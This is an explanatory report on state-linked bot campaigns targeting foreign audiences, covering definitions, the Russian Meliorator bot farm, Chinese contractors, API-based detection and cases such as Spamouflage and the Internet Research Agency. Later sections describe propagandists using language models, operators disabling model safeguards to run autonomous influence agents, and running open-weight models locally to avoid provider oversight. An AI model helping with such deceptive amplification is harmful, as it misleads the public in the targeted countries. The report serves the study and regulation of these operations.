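# State-Linked Bot Campaigns Aimed at Foreign Publics and Whether They Can Be Regulated Internationally

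## What a state-linked bot campaign is

In a state-linked bot campaign, a government, one of its agencies or a contractor uses automated social media accounts to make the government's messages look popular. Many of these campaigns target the government's own citizens. Others target people in another country, who live under different laws from the people sending the messages.

Suppose country A's embassy in country B posts on its official account that a dam built by A's engineers has halved electricity prices in B. Within an hour, 600 other accounts repost the claim. They have surnames common in B, profile pictures of young people and B's flag beside their names, and they write in the local language. One office in A's capital runs all of them with software. The dam's hashtag starts trending, so people who have never followed the embassy see it, and a newspaper in B reports that the public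 is grateful.

The embassy's own post is public diplomacy, which is a government's open communication with people in other countries. The 600 accounts, by contrast, mislead people about who is behind their posts. Each is a social media bot, an account whose posting, sharing or replying is done wholly or largely by software. Together they perform amplification, which means using likes, reposts, replies and hashtags to make a message look more popular or to carry it to more people. If the same office also pays local commentators and plants articles about the dam, the bots are one tool in an influence operation, an organised effort to change what a chosen audience believes or does, usually with its source hidden or disguised.

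Readers take fake popularity as a sign of real support, and platforms' ranking software counts it too. In *The Foundations of Cyber Social Agents*, a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Ng (2026) describes accounts that do little but repost, and explains that ranking algorithms favour the frequent, fast and repeated engagement these accounts supply. Kathleen Carley, who supervised the thesis, writes in *Social cybersecurity* (2020) that the more accounts share a story, the higher it rises in the feeds of people who pay no attention to its original source.

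### What counts as a bot

The word "bot" has so many meanings that two people arguing about bots may be talking about different things. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) traces the confusion to the 1990s and sorts the uses of the word into six types.

| Type | What it is | Does it run a social media account? |
|---|---|---|
| Crawlers and scrapers | Programs that download and index web pages, for search engines among others | No |
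| Chatbots | Programs that hold a conversation, such as Apple's Siri or a customer-service window | Seldom |
| Spambots | Hijacked computers that send junk mail, or scripts that fill comment pages and social networks with advertisements | Sometimes |
| Social bots | Software that runs an account and deals with other users | Yes |
| Sockpuppets and "trolls" | Fake identities that people run by hand | Yes |
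| Cyborgs | Accounts that a person and software run between them | Yes |

Only the last three rows have much to do with the dam. But as Gorwa and Guilbeault pointed out, the popular statistic that bots produce more than half of all web traffic mostly counts crawlers, which don't post messages to people. Eight years later, Ng still opens with a similar estimate, along with the far more relevant one that bots write about a quarter of the posts on Twitter, now X. Journalists make the opposite mistake when they use "Russian bots" for accounts that paid staff run by hand.

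In computer security, a botnet is a network of hijacked machines. Malicious software takes over thousands of computers, usually without their owners noticing, and whoever controls them can make them all send requests to one website until it stops responding. Yadav (2022), in *Political Propagation of Social Botnets*, distinguishes this from a network of social bots, which are software-run accounts that imitate people. The two can overlap, as when the Koobface botnet spread malicious links through Facebook's messaging system. The distinction matters for regulation because a state can run a bot campaign by opening accounts as any user does, without breaking into anything. A law against hacking would therefore leave most of the campaign untouched.

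The phrase "wholly or largely" in the definition of a bot requires a judgement about how much automation is enough. A person who schedules a week of posts in advance uses automation, and so does a broadcaster whose account posts headlines with an occasional human check. Nobody has fixed the share of automation at which a user becomes a cyborg or a cyborg becomes a bot, and Gorwa and Guilbeault doubted that anyone could yet. They also described people who lent their real profiles to automated campaigning in the 2017 British general election, and poorly paid "clickworkers" who like and share on order. Country A could replace its 600 bots with 600 such workers and reach the same trending list, and a rule that covered only software would not apply to them.

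Some researchers define bots as malicious. Ng collected eighteen academic definitions from 2016 to 2024, including "malicious automated agents" and accounts that impersonate real users. Ng's own definition requires neither malice nor impersonation. It covers any automated account that creates, spreads or collects content, or that forms and breaks relationships with other users. This definition is better for regulation, because an account that posts earthquake warnings uses the same technology as the 600 accounts that praised the dam.

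For that reason, Gorwa and Guilbeault proposed no single definition and instead recommended asking how a bot works, what it can do, and what people use it for. The answers for the dam accounts might be that they run on scripts that post through the platform's programming interface, can pass for local people through their public profiles, and spread a foreign government's publicity. Each answer suggests a different remedy. Tighter limits on the programming interface would probably remove many bots, since most of those on sale for Twitter in 2018 depended on it, but they would also restrict everyone else who automates anything. Twitter once removed ImpostorBuster, a bot designed to fight antisemitic accounts, apparently for breaking technical rules such as posting limits, but left those accounts in place.

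### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Of the terms platforms have coined, Facebook's "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" has spread furthest. In ordinary terms, it means accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, defines it more narrowly, requiring that fake accounts be central to the operation and that the aim be to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal.

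Disguise matters more than automation in identifying such a campaign. Fifty employees running five false profiles each would qualify without any bots, but a thousand bots openly posting weather reports would not. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) separated networks that deceive people about identity from activity that mainly pushes content to more readers, which it placed in a broader category and which typically involved little effort at concealment. The dam accounts pose as citizens of B, so they belong in the first group. If the 600 accounts had no surnames or flags and only reposted the embassy all day, the case would start to look like an effort to boost content, though the hashtag might trend just the same.

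### Actor, behaviour, content

Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explained that the company removes information operations because of what the accounts do, regardless of who runs them or what they say. Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, gave the distinction its best-known form in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), whose "ABC" stands for manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content. The Annenberg Public Policy Center notes in its summary of the paper that the American public had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content.

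One can judge each of these separately. If the price of electricity in B really did halve, the embassy's claim is true, but the 600 invented citizens have still deceived B's public about how many people care. If prices rose and the ambassador repeats the claim on television under his own name, the content is false but the behaviour is open, and any viewer can discount it as an ambassador's boast. The actor can also vary, since a shampoo company or a local party could rent the same 600 accounts for a week without changing how they operate.

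These campaigns are hard to regulate largely because a rule could target falsehoods, fake accounts or foreign governments, and each choice has problems. A ban on falsehoods would cover an ambassador who lies openly but not bots that spread accurate messages. It would also require an official to decide what is true. A rule against fake accounts avoids that danger but doesn't cover lies that a government tells openly. A rule about foreign governments needs proof of who is behind the accounts, which is usually harder to establish than whether a message is false or an account is fake. Even judgements about behaviour can be abused. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite Vietnam's government, which pressed Facebook to remove "false accounts" that had criticised it.

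James Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* extends the scheme to "ABCDE" by adding degree and effect, roughly how far a campaign spreads and what difference it makes. Both have to be measured, and a campaign can be foreign, deceptive and false even if hardly anyone sees it.

### Where "social cyber-attack" comes from

Some researchers would call the dam campaign a social cyber-attack, meaning that it manipulates people and their online connections instead of breaking into computers. The term is now used mostly in the field that Carley leads, but Rebecca Goolsby, an anthropologist at the US Office of Naval Research, was using it by September 2012, in *Letter on Security in Crowdsourcing*. She was responding to a panic in India that summer. After ethnic violence in the state of Assam, text messages and doctored photographs of riots that were not happening caused people to flee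 several cities. The police arrested one man on suspicion of sending more than 20,000 messages.

Goolsby developed the idea in a later policy memo, *On Cybersecurity, Crowdsourcing, and Social Cyber-Attack*. A social cyber-attack is either premeditated, when someone creates excitement in a network to profit from the upheaval, or opportunistic, when someone exploits excitement that already exists. No government appears in the Indian story. Goolsby could not tell how organised the perpetrators were, and guessed that they were a "hate crowd" of friends and strangers. A chart in the memo puts propaganda and bandwagon effects under "influence", separate from social cyber-attack, which covers crowd manipulation and the spreading of hysteria. The dam campaign would count as influence under that chart, not as a social cyber-attack.

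The usage has since loosened. In *Social Cybersecurity*, an article for a US Army journal, Beskow and Carley (2019) distinguished ordinary cybersecurity, in which people use technology to hack technology, from a new kind in which they use it to "hack" other people. They warned of an "information blitzkrieg" with strategic effects equal to those of the blitzkrieg in the Second World War, but offered no measurement to support the forecast. The field they describe includes much more than attacks. Carley's BEND framework for it lists sixteen manoeuvres, half of them positive, such as explaining a topic or building a group. Ng has moved further from the language of war, renaming bots "cyber social agents" and arguing that the same types of account can do good or harm.

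Calling a bot campaign an "attack" does not settle its legal status. Goolsby's test for an attack is whether someone stirs up or exploits a crowd for gain. The test does not depend on whether a state is responsible or whether another state is the victim, and it leaves out coercion, which is required for a breach of the international rule against intervening in another state's affairs. Goolsby also urged policymakers to consider new national and international sanctions against botnet operators whose creations lead to serious conflict, which suggests that the label did not already carry a penalty.

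### Why a foreign audience matters

Howard and Bradshaw (2018), in *The Global Organization of Social Media Disinformation Campaigns*, compared 28 countries and found that governments that manipulate social media most often target their own public, in democracies and authoritarian states alike. They found only a few campaigns aimed abroad, including Russian ones targeting the United States and Europe and others between China and Taiwan. Their count relies on English-language public sources and could easily miss secret work by military units, so foreign campaigns may be more common than it suggests.

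People targeted by a foreign state's bot campaign can do less about it than people targeted by their own government. A ruling party that fakes its popularity at home has to face voters, rivals and perhaps a court. When the campaign comes from abroad, people in the target country cannot vote out the other state's foreign minister, their police cannot search the office that runs the accounts, and no one in the other state has to obey their judges' orders to stop. After the Assam panic, Indian authorities arrested a number of citizens, while other perpetrators abroad, in Goolsby's words, "remained beyond the law's reach".

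Distance used to offer some protection from foreign influence. Beskow and Carley observe that influencing a society once required people inside it, or at least transmitters and leaflets close by, and a country can arrest or expel an agent on its own soil. The internet removed the need to be nearby. Campaigns now also run through platforms owned by private companies, often from a third country, that care more about keeping users worldwide than about any one nation's security. Beskow and Carley conclude that open societies are the most exposed, and contrast them with North Korea, which is largely immune to manipulation through the internet. That immunity comes from cutting its people off, which no democracy could copy.

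### From 2010 to 2026

Automated accounts multiplied on Twitter after its launch in 2006 because the company gave outside programmers easy access and encouraged them to experiment. Researchers date one of the first political uses to a 2010 special election in Massachusetts, and within two years they had recorded bots drowning out political discussion in Russia. The 2016 US presidential election brought bots to public attention, and by 2018 legislators in California and the US Senate were proposing that bots carry labels. Early bots mostly posted fixed messages or copied other users' posts, but language models can write new ones. *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, in the *Kiowa County Press*, describes a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT to write humanlike posts promoting fake news sites and cryptocurrency scams. By 2026, Ng listed language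 models alongside fixed scripts as an ordinary way to run an account, and allowed that some accounts may act with partial or full autonomy.

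## How accounts are created, run and used to amplify a message

The office used 600 accounts to praise the dam, and a newspaper in B then reported that the public was grateful. Before that could happen, people had to order and pay for the campaign, make or buy the accounts, and decide what the accounts would post. Governments divide this work differently, but the same steps recur.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
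|---|---|---|
| Order | A government's aim and money | An audience and a message |
| Contracting | The order | Software and staff to carry it out |
| Account supply | Invented or copied identities, email addresses, internet connections | Accounts that pass the platform's checks |
| Content | Speeches, articles, talking points | Posts that suit each invented person |
| Amplification | Posts and accounts | Likes, reposts, replies and sometimes a place in strangers' feeds |
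| Pickup | Apparent popularity | Real users, journalists or politicians who pass the message on |
| Reporting back | Counts of posts, followers and reactions | A report to the sponsor on what the money bought |

These steps are unusually well documented for a Russian bot farm that ran on software named Meliorator. On 9 July 2024, American authorities announced that they had seized two internet domains and searched 968 accounts on X (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*). The same day, the FBI, the US military's Cyber National Mission Force, and Dutch and Canadian agencies explained the software to social media companies in a joint advisory, *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024).

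### Sponsor and contractor

In early 2022 the leadership of RT, Russia's state-run news organisation, wanted to reach people beyond its television broadcasts. Its deputy editor-in-chief proposed a bot farm, the leadership agreed, and developers who hid their identity and location began buying the infrastructure in April. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and funding. Its members, who included RT employees, could use the bot farm. CyberScoop's *US, international authorities seize Russian AI bot farm* reports that RT's head of communications told a reporter who asked for comment that she was happy to tend her own farm, which was mostly tomatoes and strawberries.

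A campaign can go wrong before anyone opens an account, because the people who commission it may choose a message that matters to them but not to the audience. One Meliorator account, which posed as a Minneapolis resident and had 23 followers, posted a video in which Vladimir Putin described parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces that had freed them from the Nazis. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* observed that such historical grievances preoccupy Putin but are likely to mean little to most Americans.

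RT built its software in-house, but in China an industry sells comparable services. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces this industry to officials' fear of public anger. In 2016 a central directive required government units at every level to respond promptly to outbursts of criticism online. Courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices bought software to track what people wrote about them, and some suppliers also offered ways to post responses. Because criticism can start abroad, even small cities with little foreign contact now want suppliers who cover Western platforms and can control thousands of fake accounts there.

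These suppliers designed their products for a home market where censors can delete whatever the paid commentators fail to drown out. On foreign platforms they have only the commentators, and Ohlberg suggests that habits formed at home may therefore limit how well the products work there.

### Making the accounts

A Meliorator operator worked from a control panel called Brigadir. One tab held "souls", the developers' word for false identities. The operator chose a type of person, and the software filled in whatever the operator left blank, including a location, political views and a biography. It then registered an X account for the invented person.

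Platforms try to stop automated accounts at registration. X emails a code to each new account, expecting a person to type it in. Meliorator's developers ran the mail server behind their accounts' addresses, so the software could read each code and enter it without human involvement. It also made each account appear to connect from the place where its invented owner lived.

The most complete accounts had a photograph, a banner image, a name, a place and a short political biography, and they did most of the posting. Others had little more than a username and were used to "like" what someone else had shared. A third group used data gathered by a web crawler linked to a website named Nemezida. These accounts looked the most genuine because they had no AI-made parts. They built up a following and repeated disinformation from other accounts.

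Mass production also tends to make the supply of accounts easier to disrupt, because the accounts share components. All of Meliorator's email depended on two domains that the developers had bought from an American company. An FBI official told the court that seizing the domains would stop the operators from registering new accounts with those addresses and from receiving the codes they needed to pass X's checks. The developers also gave every account the same altered version of the label that a browser uses to identify itself to a website. The altered label can disguise a single account, but it links hundreds of accounts that share it, and the agencies advised platforms to look for known suspicious labels.

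X had already suspended a significant number of the accounts before the government acted. More ambitiously, the agencies advised platforms to consider checking that a human creates and operates each account, much as banks must verify who their customers are. This would raise the cost of every account in a bot farm, but it would also require the same proof from dissidents who have good reason to stay anonymous.

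### What the software did and what people did

A second tab, "thoughts", held the actions that the software could carry out for a soul or a group of souls. The software could like, share and repost, or comment on other people's posts with a video or a link. It could also match a message's topic and framing to the account's fake persona. It could answer direct messages but mostly avoided doing so, since a conversation requires replies in real time.

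People wrote the code, paid for the servers, chose what kinds of personas to invent, set up the scenarios and decided the political line. All four posts that the Justice Department gave as examples included videos, three of which showed Putin speaking. The use of artificial intelligence most clearly documented in the advisory is generating profile photographs, although the announcements emphasised the technology heavily. In this campaign, automation saved more labour in running accounts than in deciding what to say.

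Ohlberg describes platforms and phone apps from Chinese suppliers that let an administrator assign tasks to human commentators, give them talking points, schedule their comments and track who has posted what. The suppliers market these products as "smart", but they are closer to software for managing staff.

### Amplification

Meliorator's accounts repeated one another's messages in posts, replies and biographies. Most of the accounts they followed had more than 100,000 followers, which helped them to blend in. They also tried to reach other people's audiences. For example, one posed as a constituent and replied to a candidate for US federal office with a video of Putin justifying his actions in Ukraine. Bots that don't reach other people's audiences can easily end up reposting one another without any real user seeing the posts.

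Carley's BEND framework gives analysts a vocabulary for what amplification is meant to do. Its eight supportive manoeuvres fall into two groups.

The first group of manoeuvres changes who is connected to whom. To *back* is to raise an opinion leader's standing, and to *build* is to create a group or the appearance of one. To *bridge* is to connect separate groups, and to *boost* is to enlarge a group or make it seem larger. The dam accounts would be building if they started a forum for young engineers in B and followed one another so that it looked like a lively community to a real student who arrived there.

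The other group of tactics influences what people are talking about. An account can *engage* readers by bringing in a related subject that affects them, *explain* by adding detail, *excite* by stirring a pleasant emotion, or *enhance* by encouraging people already on the topic to keep going. For example, an account could excite readers by posting a video of a grandmother in B switching on her first electric heater, with a line about national pride.

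A health ministry or a football club openly uses all of the tactics that BEND covers. BEND can therefore help an analyst describe what a campaign is meant to do to a network, but not determine whether the campaign is deceptive.

### The apps behind the accounts

The official way for outside programs to post, like, follow and collect data on a platform is through its application programming interface, or API. A developer registers an app, users give it permission, and the app then acts from their accounts. Twitter's data used to include the name of the app behind each post. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used those names to study the software behind influence operations rather than the accounts or messages.

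A study of 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021 found that their accounts had used 3,877 apps. It kept only apps with at least 100 posts and between 5 and 500 users, to exclude hobby projects and mass-market programs. That left 496 apps, 8,597 accounts and about 21 million posts, of which 4.6 million were reposts. The researchers then built three networks: one linking apps with similar names, one linking apps used by the same accounts, and one linking accounts with identical patterns of app use. They read through the ten largest clusters in each network.

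Some clusters show central control quite clearly. Five apps connected with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm", together ran twelve accounts that only reposted. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours, with a correlation of about 0.75. The accounts reposted *Time* and the *Guardian* alongside invented local newspapers such as Today Pittsburgh. In the Ecuadorian operation, 260 accounts shared one social media management tool, and 5,810 of the 33,670 possible pairs closely synchronised their posts.

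Operators disguised their tools. Apps in the Saudi operation had names like "Twitter for I phone 0", and one that imitated a popular program replaced a Latin "O" in its name with the identical-looking Greek capital. Two sets of Russian accounts spread the same false stories through successive versions of one custom tool but shared no accounts, perhaps so that Twitter could not use one set to find the other.

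Pote and colleagues report that accounts in a dozen unrelated operations used 48 apps, each named "erased" followed by a string of digits. A single app appeared in operations tied to countries as far apart as Indonesia, Serbia, Cuba and Iran. They infer that somebody was renting out posting software to several clients at once, though they could not confirm it because the apps are no longer accessible. But a platform might well replace the name of any deleted app with "erased" and a number, in which case the names would show only that the apps had been deleted. The use of the same app in several operations is better evidence of a shared supplier, but unrelated operations could also use the same popular commercial product. Russian and Venezuelan accounts, for example, used the same commercial tool to post news articles automatically, with no other sign that they worked together.

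Apps can abuse account permissions without state backing. When researchers used a nearly empty test account to authorise one of a family of web games, the game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the researchers.

Pote and colleagues tested whether app names help to detect campaigns, using 26 operations mixed with ordinary accounts. The score was the chance that the method would rank a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median was 0.56 when the method used hashtags, links, reposts and timing, and 0.64 when it also used app names. Scores rose for every operation except Cuba's. App names improved the method, but it remained weak, and Twitter had already caught all the operations it was tested on.

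The study supports fairly specific rules about access. A platform that withdraws one app's permission can cut off every account that posts through it, whereas suspending accounts one by one leaves the app working. Permissions that users have granted can remain active after their accounts are suspended, so suspension should cancel them. Because an app's displayed name is easy to fake, platforms also need to know who registered it. Researchers need to see the app data, but X has made API access very expensive for them and removed app names altogether, so nobody can now repeat the study on current campaigns there.

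None of this would necessarily have stopped Meliorator. Its developers' attention to browser labels suggests that the software used X through a web browser, as a person would, and never needed the official API. Strict API rules may push careful operators to do the same.

### Pickup and reporting back

Turning apparent popularity into real attention is the hardest step to automate. CyberScoop reported in 2024 that Meta and OpenAI found that Russia's AI-assisted operations had largely failed to reach big audiences. Researchers measure separately whether such posts change the minds of the people who see them.

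Sponsors may keep paying for campaigns that fail because they depend on reports from the people who run them. Ohlberg examined one Chinese commenting system whose main features are monitoring staff, simplifying tasks and evaluating performance. Comments are easy to count, but a manager can meet a comment target without persuading anyone. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) reports that China-linked operators use generative AI to draft internal reports to the party-state. Another operation used OpenAI's models to write what looked like marketing material for its "fake social media campaigns", according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

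Internal papers from GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would track debates, build profiles of individuals and produce posts to counter them. An employee angry about pay apparently leaked the papers, which reached researchers at Vanderbilt University. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported on them that August. In the papers, GoLaxy claimed to take in four million posts from X and to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It also claimed that GoPro had "already produced certain political effects". The papers are hard to interpret because GoLaxy was promoting itself in them.

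Benson and Goldstein (2026), in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, conclude from the files that GoLaxy uses its profiles to engage and manipulate people through adaptable AI personas. There is less evidence that it did so at scale. GoLaxy tracked some 180,000 Twitter accounts while promoting Beijing's view of Hong Kong's 2020 security law, and it recommended messages for exploiting divisions in Taiwan before the 2024 election. But the Times could not establish from the documents whether GoPro had automatically generated or distributed any of this propaganda. During the pandemic, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policy.

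Most of the dated papers are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, and Ohlberg judged in April 2026 that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy denies building any bot network and calls the Times's information false, though it began removing references to its national security work from its website after the newspaper contacted it. The papers are good evidence of what a contractor with ties to Chinese intelligence wanted to sell, but weaker evidence of what its customers received.

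### What AI changed

Before language models, a government that wanted varied, original posts had to employ people to write them, sometimes in poor English. Ohlberg notes that Chinese operations lacked staff with strong enough foreign-language skills, a shortage that generative AI eases. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, reports that Iranian state propagandists used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles.

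Many researchers expected AI to produce better writing at lower cost. *Cheap Tricks*, a study by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy for the analysis firm Graphika, describes predictions that AI would make operations more sophisticated, but its subtitle is "How AI Slop Is Powering Influence Campaigns".

AI agents, programs in which a model operates other software and completes tasks on its own, are a larger change. In September 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that had built agents on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with posts and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would have made a model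 refuse. American officials told the New York Times that it was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage, and also called the campaigns crude.

*Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) reports that investigators concluded the Chinese and Iranian campaigns were state-backed and traced two Israeli ones to private companies. The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in comments containing popular memes and attacks on the Republican Party. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, a respectable number for a crude campaign, but the count does not show how many followers were real or read the posts.

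The best view of the mechanics comes from IntelEye, one of the Israeli firms, whose agents commented on Israel's coming election, both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu. A US official said the agents had created thousands of accounts. According to The Jerusalem Post's article on the *NYT* investigation, the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said IntelEye had instead bought 10,000 accounts and given them to the agents for defensive research. He said that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and that the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement. If Sellek is right, the agents did not create these accounts.

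On that evidence, AI has made it easy to produce posts but not to obtain working accounts. Data on X in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, from the contractor Two Six Technologies, are consistent with this. The company counted between 5,000 and 11,000 active inauthentic accounts each for Russia and China throughout 2024–2026, with no major increase, while the number of posts halved. Operators were mostly reusing old accounts for new campaigns. They have not widely used agents to open new ones, which Two Six says may be because they lack the skill or because X keeps agents out well enough. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts there, far more than Two Six counted, so the total depends heavily on which accounts one counts. Two Six's data also cover only X, whereas the agents in the September campaigns worked on four platforms.

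When a propagandist uses Claude or ChatGPT, the provider can see the requests, close the account and publish what it found, which is how several of these operations became known. Propagandists can avoid this oversight by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own machines, where no company can shut it down, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Times. The platform that hosts the accounts may then be the only company able to notice the campaign.

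## Documented cases of governments amplifying their messages abroad

Governments rarely admit to these campaigns, so the public learns of them when a platform, an AI company, a newspaper or a prosecutor uncovers one and publishes the findings. The record therefore leans towards careless or very large campaigns. Investigators also see only part of each campaign they uncover. Meta can count accounts on Facebook but may not know who paid for them, while OpenAI can read a propagandist's requests to ChatGPT but has to search the web to find out how the answers were used.

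In the dam campaign, fake accounts amplified material that an embassy had openly published. Other governments use no official accounts and instead post as invented local people, and many hire a company to do either. Most documented campaigns combine these methods.

### Official material pushed by fake accounts

Around 2008, the US military's Special Operations Command set up foreign-language news sites for readers in the Middle East, Central Asia and South Asia, with a plain notice that the US military sponsored them. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014. The sites came back under new names, and the notice moved to footers and "About" pages, which people who arrive from a social media link seldom read. Social media accounts with invented identities then shared some links to the sites.

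*Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) describes how a pro-American campaign was exposed. Twitter and Meta removed well over 100 accounts, and in August 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika published an analysis that DiResta co-wrote. The operators had used AI-generated faces, set up front news outlets and coordinated their tweets. They mostly repeated familiar American positions on Iran and Afghanistan but also spread wild rumours, including one that the bodies of Afghan refugees were coming back from Iran with organs missing. Hardly anyone responded to the posts. That September, according to the Washington Post, a senior Pentagon official told military commands to re-examine their online influence work, partly out of concern that fake personas would damage American credibility even when the posts were true.

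The Pentagon's contractors now seem to pay to reach their audience instead. DiResta traced seven newer sites to the older ones through shared code and advertising accounts. General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor on the 2008 programme, runs Google ads for all seven, though this does not prove who controls what they publish. Posts from the sites' accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. More than 56 million of those went to 227 posts from Entorno Diario, a site about Latin America. Its English-language account posted similar articles but got 2,426 views from 135 posts. The gap is hard to explain unless somebody paid to promote the Spanish account.

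The people who saw these posts appear to have been real, and some of them asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether the articles were true. The articles were mostly accurate. DiResta checked 42 of Entorno Diario's articles with the help of two language models and found one major factual error. But none of the Grok replies DiResta reviewed mentioned that the US government had paid for the site. A ban on bots would not affect this campaign, which doesn't appear to use any.

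China's longest-running campaign began with crude methods. Graphika, which has tracked it since 2019, named it Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage", because its accounts hid political posts among unrelated filler. Graphika's *The Americans* reports that they spread pro-China videos and cartoons on more than 40 platforms. In August 2023 Meta removed 7,704 Facebook accounts, 954 Pages, 15 Groups and 15 Instagram accounts linked to the campaign, according to The Hill's *Meta says it disrupted ‘largest known cross-platform’ China-linked disinformation campaign*. The campaign targeted people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and Taiwan, and Chinese speakers elsewhere.

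Meta also named a likely operator for the first time, linking the network to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement" in *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023). According to The Washington Times (2023), Meta's investigators thought the operators worked from different parts of China and received their internet access and content from a central source.

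The operation continued after the accounts were removed. By 2024 Spamouflage was using OpenAI's tools to debug code and write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, as Axios' *OpenAI says its tools were used in foreign influence campaigns* (2024) recorded, and some of its accounts were claiming to be American voters. Graphika also found it using AI against a small target, the elections of the Tibetan government-in-exile. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes this as part of Beijing's long effort to weaken that government's standing. In June and July 2026 Spamouflage circulated doctored flyers for events that critics of the Communist Party were organising in Europe and the United States. Fulde-Hardy (2026), in *Save the Date for Spamouflage*, calls this a new tactic for the operation.

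OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations". According to the user, the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, working on more than 300 foreign platforms as well as Chinese ones. They had posted millions of times on Chinese networks but only tens of thousands of times on foreign ones, a modest output for so many people. One prompt named a website that OpenAI had already tied to Spamouflage in 2024.

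In October 2025 the same user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included fake accounts complaining about the cost of living and emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to edit a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI's investigators found the report's hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, beside cartoons of Takaichi. The most-viewed cartoon on Pixiv had 108 views. The user admitted that platforms had closed almost 200 of the accounts within days.

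The staff spent much of their time silencing people. They claimed to have posted insults under the dissident Hui Bo's tweets until he argued back, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of accounts under his name so that anyone searching for him would find the wrong one. These tactics require patient staff more than software. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but when it checked in November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account and the impostor accounts filled the search results.

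### Invented locals

The Internet Research Agency set the pattern for this method in the 2016 US election. Employees of the St Petersburg company, which was financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman close to the Kremlin, worked shifts writing as Americans. They ran Facebook pages for black activists, gun owners and opponents of immigration, and a Twitter account that posed as the voice of Tennessee Republicans and gathered more than 100,000 followers. Facebook identified 470 accounts controlled by the agency and Twitter identified 3,814, according to Special Counsel Robert Mueller's 2019 report on Russian interference.

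Twitter also found 50,258 automated accounts that it linked to Russia and that had tweeted about the 2016 US election. People often confuse this number with figures for the Internet Research Agency, but Twitter did not attribute these accounts to the agency. The agency did use some bots to repost its own material, but employees ran the accounts that Americans followed and argued with. The platforms removed the agency's accounts in 2017, and in February 2018 a US grand jury indicted three companies and thirteen Russians, who were beyond the reach of American police.

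Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had run a secret campaign in the Philippines, using accounts that posed as Filipinos, against Chinese face masks, test kits and Sinovac, the first Covid vaccine available there. Reporters identified at least 300 accounts on X that matched descriptions from former military officials. Almost all were created in the summer of 2020, and many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The campaign later spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts told Muslims that the vaccine might contain pork gelatine and so be forbidden to them. When Reuters asked X about the accounts, the company judged from their activity and its own data that they were part of a coordinated bot campaign, and removed them.

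A senior Defense Department official acknowledged to Reuters that the U.S. military had secretly disparaged China's vaccine in developing countries. The acknowledgment is unusual because outsiders have had to infer the sponsor of almost every other campaign. The military had ended the effort by mid-2021. Reuters named General Dynamics Information Technology, which now advertises the seven news sites, as the main contractor.

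#### The data-centre accounts

The latest campaigns in this style concern the electricity that AI uses. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that had written comments and made images blaming new data centres for families' rising power bills. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes fake people, some posing as Chinese immigrants to the United States, who cheered on an influencer critical of the country. The users also asked for code to automate logins and manage replies across several platforms. OpenAI called the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon", a fair name because many Americans already held the view it promoted. According to OpenAI, users in a second cluster, which attacked US tariffs, told ChatGPT to leave Xi Jinping out of its pictures and show only Donald Trump.

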